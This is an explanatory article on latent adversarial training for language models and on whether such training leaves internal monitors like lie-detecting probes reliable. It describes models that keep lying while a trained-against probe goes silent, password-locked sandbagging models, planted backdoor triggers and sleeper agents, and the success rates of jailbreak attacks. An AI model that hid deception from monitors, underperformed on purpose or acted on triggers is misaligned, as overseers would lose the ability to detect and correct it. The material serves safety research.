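# Latent adversarial training and the reliability of internal monitors

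## Hidden activations, internal monitors and the worry about training on them

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method of fine-tuning a neural network, which means training it further after its main training is over. An optimization procedure, the adversary, alters the numbers inside the network so as to cause bad outputs, and the training adjusts the network until its outputs stay good regardless. Researchers have used the method on language models to remove hidden triggers and suppress hazardous knowledge, and to make models harder to trick into harmful answers. (The abbreviation also stands for linear artificial tomography, an unrelated technique.)

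Developers increasingly monitor the same hidden activations for signs of deception or misuse that a model's text does not show. Training that changes these activations could make the monitoring less reliable. Several researchers have raised this worry about training a model directly on the output of a lie detector or other internal monitor. LAT uses no such monitor, but it also works through a model's activations, and few experiments have tested how it affects later monitoring.

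### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96). The model then uses the final vectors to compute probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. "Hidden" and "latent" mean only that activations lie between input and output. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them.

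Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, keep a running vector called the residual stream at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Information written by one layer stays in the stream until another layer deletes it, so a detector attached halfway through the model can pick up something computed several layers earlier.

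The stream has no built-in coordinate system. If every vector in it were rotated, and the weight matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the model's outputs would be exactly the same, but a detector calibrated on the original model would point in the wrong direction. Ordinary training does not perform exact rotations, but it can shift where information is stored. Representation drift is any change during training in how a model encodes a concept, whether or not anything rewarded the change.

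### Probes and other internal monitors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from activations. The commonest kind is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Suppose a model has only two numbers in its residual stream, and a lie-detecting probe has weights w = (2, −1) and constant b = −1. When the model answers honestly, its activation is (1, 2) and the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. When it lies, the activation is (2, 1) and the score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. An alarm with a threshold of zero goes off for the lie but not for the honest answer. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the two scores to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.88.

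Fitting a probe means choosing w and b from labelled examples while the model's weights stay fixed. To build a probe for toxic language, Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a small Gemma model reply to 500 toxic comments and used a separate text classifier to label each reply. They averaged the activations over each reply's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits one linear probe at each of six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the network, to catch sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words.

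Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. The researchers also found that existing probe designs, when fitted on short prompts, failed on long ones.

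A badly fitted probe can also make a model look as if it is hiding what it knows. Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes on a model that training had rewarded for false answers. Probes fitted only on contexts in which the model complied and answered truthfully scored near zero, while probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer. In the compliant examples, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give, so a probe fitted only on them can't distinguish the two. An auditor therefore has to rule out a badly fitted probe before concluding that the model is concealing what it knows.

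Two other kinds of monitor appear often in the literature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, which researchers then try to name. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic applied to its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An anomaly detector flags activations that differ from a record of normal ones, so researchers don't need to predict what the bad behaviour will look like. One detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The term "internal monitor" covers all of these detectors.

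### Reading audits and perturbing audits

A reading audit applies such monitors without changing the model's computation. For instance, when Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use.

In a perturbing audit, the auditor changes the model's activations and observes what the model does. Steering replaces an activation h with h + kr, where r is a direction and k a strength. The direction often comes from subtracting a model's activations on one set of prompts from its activations on an opposing set, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes. Ablation removes the component of h along r, so if r has length one, h becomes h − (h · r)r. With r = (1, 0) and an activation of (2, 1), steering at strength 3 gives (5, 1) and ablation gives (0, 1). *Causal Localization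 of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) also rescales the ablated vector to its original length, so that the effect of removing the direction is not confused with the effect of a weaker signal. An auditor can also add random noise, which some researchers call fuzzing.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish the concepts that a model encodes from the concepts that it relies on. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. An auditor can find that representation by reading the model's activations, but must change it and see whether the decision changes to learn whether the model relies on it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls for interventions only when an auditor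 makes a causal claim.

Perturbing a model's activations can reveal what ordinary testing misses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) steered models on four decision-making tasks and found substantial bias that tests on inputs and outputs often failed to detect. But such results describe a model whose activations have been artificially altered. Arditi and colleagues found that a single vector in the residual stream switches refusal on and off in chat models. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) cites this finding and argues that such control does not by itself imply that any prompt could do the same.

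In theory, LAT affects the two kinds of audit differently. A perturbing audit disturbs the model in roughly the way LAT's adversary did during training, so a model may pass because it was trained against that sort of disturbance, even though the bad behaviour survives elsewhere. A reading audit avoids this problem because it does not disturb the model, but it depends on the concept still being represented where the monitor reads.

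### Behaviour that training suppresses without removing

Developers use LAT for three problems. A backdoor, or trojan, is bad behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a patch of pixels that makes an image classifier give a wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists examples including persuasive text, role-play, rare languages and pictures made of keyboard characters. Unlearning is training meant to remove specified knowledge, for instance about weapons.

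Researchers also use backdoors as stand-ins for deceptive reasoning. As *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out, researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. They instead plant a backdoor and test whether their monitors catch it, though a planted trigger may be easier or harder to find than a disposition that arose by itself.

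In all three cases the difficulty is that ordinary fine-tuning checks only outputs. A shallow internal change that leaves the old ability in place can be enough, provided it corrects the outputs on the training examples. Casper and colleagues cite Jain and co-workers, who likened fine-tuning to altering a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. They also cite studies in which unwanted abilities returned after a little further fine-tuning or after pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights. A backdoor makes the problem worse because a developer who does not know the trigger has no failing example to train on.

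*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of models retaining an ability that their test scores don't show. Sandbagging means concealing capabilities during an evaluation. In a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, a red team trained two models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and mixed them with three harmless models. An auditor who relied on the scores would have thought the two sandbagging models lacked the ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both.

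The contest also tested probes under conditions resembling real use. Deception probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, but they also flagged harmless models that the red team had given odd habits, such as using double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors had transcripts, prompting and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. The errors came mostly from the transcripts and prompting, which often made harmless models look suspicious, and the probes were too hard to calibrate for the auditors to correct them. Internal monitors can therefore be wrong even when no training has targeted the activations they measure.

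### When the measure becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put this in its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this idea to AI benchmarks.

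Suppose a developer adds a probe penalty, a term in the training loss that punishes the model when a lie detector fires. Training then lowers the detector's score, which can happen in two ways in the two-number example. The model can stop lying, so that its activation is the honest (1, 2), with a score of −1. Or it can keep lying with an activation of (2, 4), which also scores 4 − 4 − 1 = −1. The penalty and the detector's reading are the same in both cases, so a model trained until its lie detector is silent may be honest or may be lying undetected.

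Researchers speak of obfuscated activations when a model's bad behaviour persists but its activations look benign to a monitor. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. Fel and colleagues stress that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, follows whatever route lowers the loss. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection to training on monitors in 2022, in a line quoted in Steven Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Some have concluded that developers should keep certain monitors, or all of them, out of training to provide an independent check.

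The example also shows that lies can remain detectable after the old probe stops flagging them. Lies now sit at (2, 4) and honest answers at (1, 2). The old probe was fitted before the training and fails, but a new probe fitted on the trained model, with weights (0, 1) and constant −3, separates them perfectly, scoring lies 1 and honest answers −1. If training had moved the lies to exactly (1, 2), no probe could have separated them at that layer. Fel and colleagues therefore grade monitorability by how much of the original linear probe an auditor has to change. The mildest test reuses the probe unchanged. If that fails, the auditor can refit it at the same layer, then try a nonlinear probe there, then look at other layers. If those fail too, a separate model can judge the text, which may catch the behaviour but cannot show that anything remains readable inside the model under audit.

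Experiments support the worry under some conditions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against a fixed probe soon satisfied it but kept the unwanted behaviour, whereas continually refitting the probe during training improved behaviour.

The same work lists LAT among the methods that train directly on internal representations, but LAT differs from probe penalties in one respect. In Casper and colleagues' version, the loss compares the model's final output with the desired output while an adversary perturbs the activations in between, and it includes no probe score. Byrnes's essay attributes the danger to feeding a monitor's output back into the training signal. LAT does not do this, so nothing in its loss rewards the model for looking innocent to a detector.

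That does not settle whether detectors still work afterwards. Wehner and Fritz found that probes lost accuracy on a model they had trained with only a text classifier, though they used one small model and a single run. LAT also perturbs the network's hidden activations, possibly along the directions that monitors read. If this only shifts the model's representations, an auditor can fix the problem by fitting a new probe. More seriously, LAT might leave some bad behaviour in place and make it undetectable even to new probes, without anyone intending it.

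## How latent adversarial training works

LAT adapts adversarial training, a method researchers developed for image classifiers. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Adversarial training searches for such changes and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. LAT applies the same procedure to the network's activations instead of its input.

### From image classifiers to the Agent and the Surgeon

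In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2017) perturbed the intermediate layers of image classifiers, mainly to improve accuracy on new images. At each layer, they stored the direction of change that would have increased the loss on the previous batch, then shifted the current batch's activations in that direction. This added almost no computation, because ordinary training already computes those directions. In a small test network, the method raised accuracy from 39.5% to 43.3%, while adversarial training on the pixels raised it to 40.5%.

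Safety researchers came to a similar idea through a different problem. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considered a model that behaves well throughout training but badly on some input it meets only after deployment. Adversarial training can't correct this unless it finds such an input. In one of his examples, the model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody had published the factors when he wrote. The model can check a proposed pair by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to factor the number to write the input.

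Hubinger built on a suggestion by the researcher Paul Christiano that the adversary should only have to describe a bad situation, such as an input that contains the factors, and not construct it. Christiano set two conditions. If the model would behave unacceptably in some situation, the adversary should be able to find a description of that situation easily. The model must also be able to behave acceptably under every description the rules allow.

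Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) turned this into a procedure on activations. The model in training is called the "Agent". A "Surgeon" changes the Agent's activations to make the output as bad as possible, for instance by adding 5 to one neuron. Training then updates the Agent while treating those changes as fixed. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure, because a complex model in that role might itself be misaligned.

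### Why a switch may be easier to flip than its trigger is to find

A model that reacts to the factors of RSA-2048 must compute somewhere whether it has seen them, and the result must affect its later layers. The Surgeon can change that result directly, without factoring the number. Jermyn compares the effect to an intrusive thought. The Agent's activations represent something bad although the input is harmless, and training teaches the Agent not to act on that representation.

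Activations are also easier to search than text. They vary continuously, so a gradient indicates which small change would make the output worse. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to improve a prompt by trying many substitutions. Casper and colleagues point out that the adversary can also reach states that no real input produces. If a model behaves well under every perturbation in some set, it also behaves well under any trigger whose effect on the activations falls within that set, even if nobody knows the trigger. But this guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that moves the activations further than the adversary could.

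Readers of Jermyn's post raised several objections. One doubted that finding the right internal change would be any easier than finding a bad input. Another imagined a single activation that is tiny until the factors appear and then becomes very large. A Surgeon limited to small changes in each activation couldn't raise it far enough and would have to alter the many earlier activations that feed into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Most later work on language models uses a limit of this kind. A third reader asked whether the training might push the Agent to encrypt its internals, which would matter to anyone monitoring them.

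Jermyn thought that LAT could not repair a model that was already robustly deceptive, and that developers should apply it from the start of training. The main experiments on language models have instead used it to fine-tune finished models.

### The objective

Split the network at the layer where the adversary acts. The earlier layers, f, turn a prompt x into activations f(x), and the later layers, g, turn those into probabilities for the output. Let y be the desired output and L a loss that is small when the model gives y a high probability. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights, θ, to make L(g(f(x)), y) small. LAT adds a perturbation δ to the activations:

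min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the most damaging perturbation for each training example. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that perturbation. ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, usually its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is the perturbation bound.

This is untargeted LAT, the version that Casper and colleagues used. The adversary only has to make y less likely, and nonsense will do as well as harmful text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for a range of problems. Here the adversary pushes the model towards a particular bad output, ỹ, and training then teaches the model to produce y under the resulting perturbation:

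δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

min over θ of Σ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

To make a model resist jailbreaks, they gave each harmful request two completions, a harmful one, r, and a refusal, c. If P(r) and P(c) are the probabilities that the perturbed model gives them, the adversary minimizes

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and the model minimizes the same expression with r and c exchanged. The adversary therefore makes the harmful text likelier and the refusal less likely, and the weight update does the reverse. In their comparison, the untargeted version cost less general ability but gave much weaker protection against some attacks.

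Backdoor removal and unlearning use different losses. For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the expression above with direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model to prefer one reply to another, with the preferences reversed for the adversary. For unlearning, the adversary makes the unwanted text more likely and training makes it less likely.

LAT has also been combined with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random vector at one layer. RMU's loss acts directly on the activations, whereas the other losses used with LAT depend only on the model's outputs. If a monitor fails on a model trained with both methods, the cause may therefore be RMU rather than LAT.

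### A worked example

Suppose the later layers compute a harmfulness score, w · h − 5, from an activation h, and the model gives a harmful answer when the score is above zero. The vector w is part of the model, not a probe, so training the model can change it. With w = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the score is 3 − 5 = −2, so the model does not give a harmful answer.

Now suppose an adversary can change h by at most 0.5. The score rises fastest in the direction of w, which has length 5, so the worst perturbation is 0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.3, 0.4). This adds 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5 to the score, bringing it to 0.5. The answer becomes harmful even though the prompt is the same. In general, the worst score is the unperturbed score plus ε times the length of w.

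Training can halve w to (1.5, 2). The unperturbed score then falls to −3.5, and the same perturbation adds only 1.25, for a worst case of −2.25. Training could also keep w fixed and change the earlier layers so that the prompt produces h = (0.5, 0). The unperturbed score would again be −3.5, and the worst case would be −1. Both changes make the model safe against this adversary, but only the second changes the activation that a monitor would read.

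The example also shows how LAT might disable a trigger that never appears in training. Suppose a backdoor trigger moves h a distance of 1 in the direction of w, to (1.6, 0.8). The original model scores 3 and misbehaves. The model with halved weights scores −1 and does not misbehave, although the trigger moved the activation twice as far as the adversary could. A stronger trigger that moves h a distance of 2, to (2.2, 1.6), still scores 1.5, so that backdoor survives. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for attacks on text. Fu and co-workers found that training against adversarial suffixes of one length can protect a model against much longer ones.

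Random noise would be much weaker than an adversarial perturbation. In a space with d dimensions, a random perturbation typically changes the score by about 1/√d as much as the worst one of the same size. The residual stream of Meta's Llama-2-7B, which many of these experiments use, has 4,096 dimensions, so the factor is 1/64. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues saw a similar gap in an image classifier. Adversarial changes made the network confuse two classes of picture that stayed easy to separate under random changes of the same intensity. Casper and colleagues included random perturbations as a control for this reason, and LAT usually did better.

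### One training step

Real networks are nonlinear, so no formula gives the worst perturbation, and the adversary has to search for it. A step of targeted LAT runs roughly as follows.

1. Run a batch of prompts through the model up to the layers that the adversary will perturb.
2. Keep the weights fixed and compute how the adversary's loss changes with each entry of δ. Move δ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
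3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. With a bound of 0.5, for example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.4). Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. This search is called projected gradient descent.
4. Keep δ fixed, run the model with the perturbation in place and compute the loss on the desired completion.
5. Compute a second loss on ordinary requests with no perturbation, and update the weights to lower both losses.

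After training, the developer discards the adversary and the model runs normally.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used LAT as a baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* and reported their settings in full. Their adversary takes 16 steps under a bound of 6.0, and four weight updates follow. Training lasts 500 steps. They train low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the original weights, and leave those weights unchanged. The adversary tries to raise the loss on the harmless completion minus the loss on the harmful one, and the model is trained to lower that same quantity.

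Step 5 prevents the model from learning to refuse everything, which would satisfy the loss in step 4. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions. With Llama-2 they fine-tuned on ordinary conversations between the adversarial updates. With the more capable Llama-3 they used a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original:

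KL[ P_original(output | x) ‖ P_new(output | x) ]

The penalty is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was generally found to work better than fine-tuning on example conversations, possibly because those conversations can be worse than what a capable model would write, and fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate them. Both methods preserve the model's outputs on ordinary requests, but neither requires the activations behind those outputs to stay the same.

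### Layers, tokens and the perturbation bound

Jermyn wanted to keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers. If the aim is to stop a model from ever writing "kill", a Surgeon near the output can always make the model write it by pushing the activations towards that word, and the model learns nothing useful. He also suggested restricting the Surgeon to perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, so that it could not replace the model's whole state.

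Later researchers chose layers mostly by trial and error. Casper and colleagues perturbed a single layer and got the best results early in the network, at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. They also tried perturbing the attention mechanism but got better results with the residual stream. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own bound, and settled on four spread evenly through the network. For jailbreaks they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. In Llama-2-7B, layer 30 is close to the output, where Jermyn had advised against intervening. Neither group limited the adversary to a small share of the activations.

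In their targeted version, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt tokens. The adversary optimizes the perturbation δ on the harmful completion, while the model trains on the harmless one. Both completions share the prompt, but a perturbation fitted to the words of one completion would make little sense when applied to the other.

The bound is the most important setting and the hardest to choose. In the worked example, an adversary with a bound below 0.4 could never make the original model misbehave, because 5 × 0.4 only just cancels the score of −2. If the bound is too small, the adversary fails and training has little to correct. If it is too large, the adversary succeeds whatever the model does, or the model learns to resist it by ignoring much of its input. A large perturbation can also push activations into states that no prompt would produce, and training on those may not improve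 the model's behavior in real use. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch.

A length of 6.0 is also hard to interpret by itself because activations vary more in some directions than in others. The same distance may be a normal fluctuation in one direction and an extreme value in another. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the limit by each neuron's usual variation and found no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a related correction when removing knowledge of Harry Potter. The correction was followed by weaker unlearning but a smaller loss of general ability. But they also switched to low-rank adapters in the same experiment, so the correction may not explain the change. Both groups ran LAT with a range of limits and compared the results.

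Settings that suit one model can damage another. Assogba and colleagues trained four models with the same settings. On an instruction-following test, Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell from 80.2 to 76.5 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 84.5 to 17.4. Llama's replies to harmful requests also became far less fluent. They did not vary the bound separately, so another setting could be the cause. Either way, a model this badly damaged would be a poor subject for testing whether LAT affects monitors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that results depended heavily on the data, layers and bound, and that training needed special handling for numerical errors. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

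### Perturbing embeddings, and one perturbation for all prompts

A simpler variant perturbs the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the adversary change each prompt token's embedding separately. They limit each change to 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of the model's embeddings, depending on the model, and search for ten steps. As in targeted LAT, the adversary makes a harmful completion more likely, and training teaches the model to refuse anyway.

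Their main aim was to save computing time. An earlier method, R2D2, trains against suffixes made of real tokens, and finding each suffix takes about 128 times as much computation as finding an embedding perturbation. When the researchers ran the same fine-tuning on a small Gemma model without the perturbations, it gained no robustness. They also varied the bound and a second setting on that model. Larger bounds increased robustness but reduced general ability. At the extremes, one model was robust but useless, and another was less robust than before training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this kind of training mathematically in simplified transformers.

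An embedding perturbation enters at the bottom of the network, so the adversary can only affect a switch in the middle through the layers below it, while LAT can act on it directly. Many experiments combine the two. The jailbreak-resistant Llama-2 models of Sheshadri and colleagues were trained with refusal training, embedding perturbations and LAT, and Assogba and colleagues perturbed the embeddings as well as three later layers. A change in such a model's activations may therefore not come from the hidden-layer perturbations alone.

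In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed a form of targeted LAT for backdoors. They first compared the activations of several backdoored models with and without the trigger. At layer 9 of 32, triggers that differed in wording, length and position shifted the activations in a fairly consistent direction. This gives some support to Jermyn's idea of a switch, at least for backdoors that researchers plant.

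BEEAR therefore looks for a single perturbation that works on every prompt, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues compute a new one for each example. It adds this perturbation to the last few tokens at one layer. The search starts from zero and minimizes

L(harmful reply) − L(safe reply)

averaged over a set of harmful requests. The harmful reply can be as short as the word "Sure", so the developer needs to know neither the trigger nor exactly what the backdoor does. Training then teaches the model to give safe replies with the perturbation in place, along with normal answers to ordinary prompts without it. The two stages alternate until performance on a separate set of examples settles. The published algorithm sets no explicit limit on the perturbation's size, but the need to work on every prompt at once restricts the adversary in another way. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared perturbations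 of this sort may be easier to interpret than separate ones, and may better target the main mechanisms behind a model's bad outputs.

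## What it removes: experiments on backdoors, jailbreaks and hazardous knowledge

Nearly all the published evidence on LAT is behavioural. Researchers train a model, give it prompts or pictures, and score its outputs. In most of these experiments, LAT did better than the methods it was compared with or added to. The exceptions include a few runs that strengthened a backdoor and several that badly damaged the model's other abilities. The language models tested all have fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

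### Backdoors planted in image and text classifiers

Casper and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves so that they would have the triggers for the final test. They fine-tuned each model on poisoned data until it had learned the backdoors. Then they fine-tuned it again on data without triggers, using LAT, random perturbations of the activations, or adversarial training on the input. The input-space adversary changed pixels for images and token embeddings for text.

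The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Four of its eight triggers were patches 64 pixels square, and the other four were features that already appear in some photographs. Each trigger made the network give a wrong label that the researchers had picked at random. They also tested the network against 18 attacks that none of the training methods had used.

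Training with stronger perturbations can make a model more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures, so comparing methods at only one setting would be misleading. Casper and colleagues therefore ran each method with several perturbation bounds and saved the model at several points in training. They plotted the change in each saved model's ordinary accuracy against the change in its robustness. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the frontier of best trade-offs.

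For images, every model on the frontier came from LAT. Measured by the area under the frontier, LAT's improvement exceeded that of input-space training by 68% for both the new attacks and the patch triggers, but by only 1.5% for triggers that occur naturally in photographs. Input-space training, which perturbs pixels, left most of the saved models more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

The differences were much smaller for DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier that flags passages describing people being injured. Each backdoor was a specific mislabeled passage, repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT outperformed embedding-space training by 1.1% on adversarial passages written by people and by 1.0% on the backdoors. It did best where accuracy and robustness were evenly balanced, while other methods produced some of the models elsewhere on the frontier.

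Comparing frontiers favours a method that works very well at a few settings. Casper and colleagues could identify those settings because they had the triggers. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't measure how well each saved model resists it, so can't pick the best one. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than input-space training.

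### Training that strengthened a backdoor

The same group's experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat gave mixed results. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and added eight backdoors, each of which made the model respond to a keyword with a nonsensical string. Then they trained it on 10,000 desirable examples with each method. They ran the experiment twice with the same eight backdoors, once using conversations from an Anthropic dataset and once using the BeaverTails dataset.

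The researchers measured forgetting by computing the model's loss on the nonsensical strings, where a higher loss means the model is less likely to produce them. LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than embedding-space training on the Anthropic data, but less effectively on BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, however, LAT was better at making harmful replies less likely, so a developer who checked only those replies would have chosen the method that was worse at removing the backdoors.

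With some settings and stopping points, the loss on the nonsensical strings fell, which meant the backdoor had become more entrenched even though the clean data contained no triggers. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations, and ordinary test scores would not have revealed it.

Earlier in 2024, Evan Hubinger and co-workers reported a similar effect in their work on "sleeper agents", using a model they had built to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that adversarial training could strengthen this backdoor instead of removing it. If the adversary finds other prompts that cause bad behaviour but never finds the trigger, the model may learn to behave well on those prompts while still responding to the trigger.

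### Backdoors whose behaviour is roughly known

Targeted LAT was designed partly to remove backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five language models that Javier Rando and co-workers built for a backdoor-finding competition. The models normally refuse harmful requests but comply when the prompt contains a keyword such as "SpyL4bb".

The training used a separate collection of harmful text, because a targeted adversary needs some example of the output it should cause. It did not use the triggers or the models' replies to them. The experiment therefore represents a developer who knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what sets it off.

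Sheshadri and colleagues compared a baseline of direct preference optimization (DPO) towards harmless replies with the same training under adversarial perturbations at four layers. They scored the results with a separate reward model that Rando's group had trained to distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones. Higher scores mean safer replies.

| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
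|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | 3.08 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left every model with a negative score under its trigger, and made one of them slightly worse. With LAT added, no score was below zero. Adding LAT slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across dozens of academic subjects. The drop was a point or less in nine of ten comparisons and 2.3 points in the tenth.

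The last two columns suggest that the triggers still had some effect. An odd word in the prompt may lower the score a little even without a backdoor, but "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered it by 3.95 points, about half as much as in the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran a version in which the training prompts included a competition team's guesses at the triggers. This improved all five scores, but the "ILoveAppleJuice" model still reached only 0.69.

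They describe LAT as a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. That claim goes further than their experiment supports, because the experiment did not include Hubinger's models and gave the adversary a good idea of the bad behaviour. A backdoor that inserted subtle flaws into code, for instance, would have little in common with harmful chat replies. Untargeted LAT does not need an example of the bad output, but it gave mixed results on Llama-2.

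### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, the baseline was refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful replies less likely on a set of harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues added perturbations to the embeddings and four hidden layers during this training. They then attacked the models in six ways and used a language model to judge whether each attack succeeded. The success rates for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were as follows.

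| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training, embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR: a second model keeps rewriting the prompt | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling: the attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt: a gradient-guided search for adversarial tokens | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG: a stronger search of the same kind | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
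| GCG with many examples of compliance in the prompt | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, whereas refusal training alone left it unchanged. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones in style.

Sheshadri and colleagues used only Llama-2 to compare LAT with R2D2, which trains on adversarial suffixes made of real tokens. R2D2 used 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training alone, while refusal training combined with LAT used 9 times as much. The combination took about one thirty-sixth as many GPU hours as R2D2 and resisted most attacks at least as well. The PAIR attack, for example, succeeded 2.5% of the time against the combination and 6.5% against R2D2.

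The Llama-2 experiment also included a model trained with embedding perturbations but not hidden-layer ones, and the embedding perturbations account for most of the improvement. PAIR succeeded 12.2% of the time after refusal training alone, 3.0% with embedding perturbations added, and 2.5% with LAT added as well. The difference between the last two rates is smaller than the experimental error. For GCG the rates were 21.0%, 1.9% and 0.7%, so the hidden-layer perturbations did help against that attack. The Llama-3 experiment had no such comparison, so the improvement in the table may owe as much to embedding perturbations as to hidden-layer ones.

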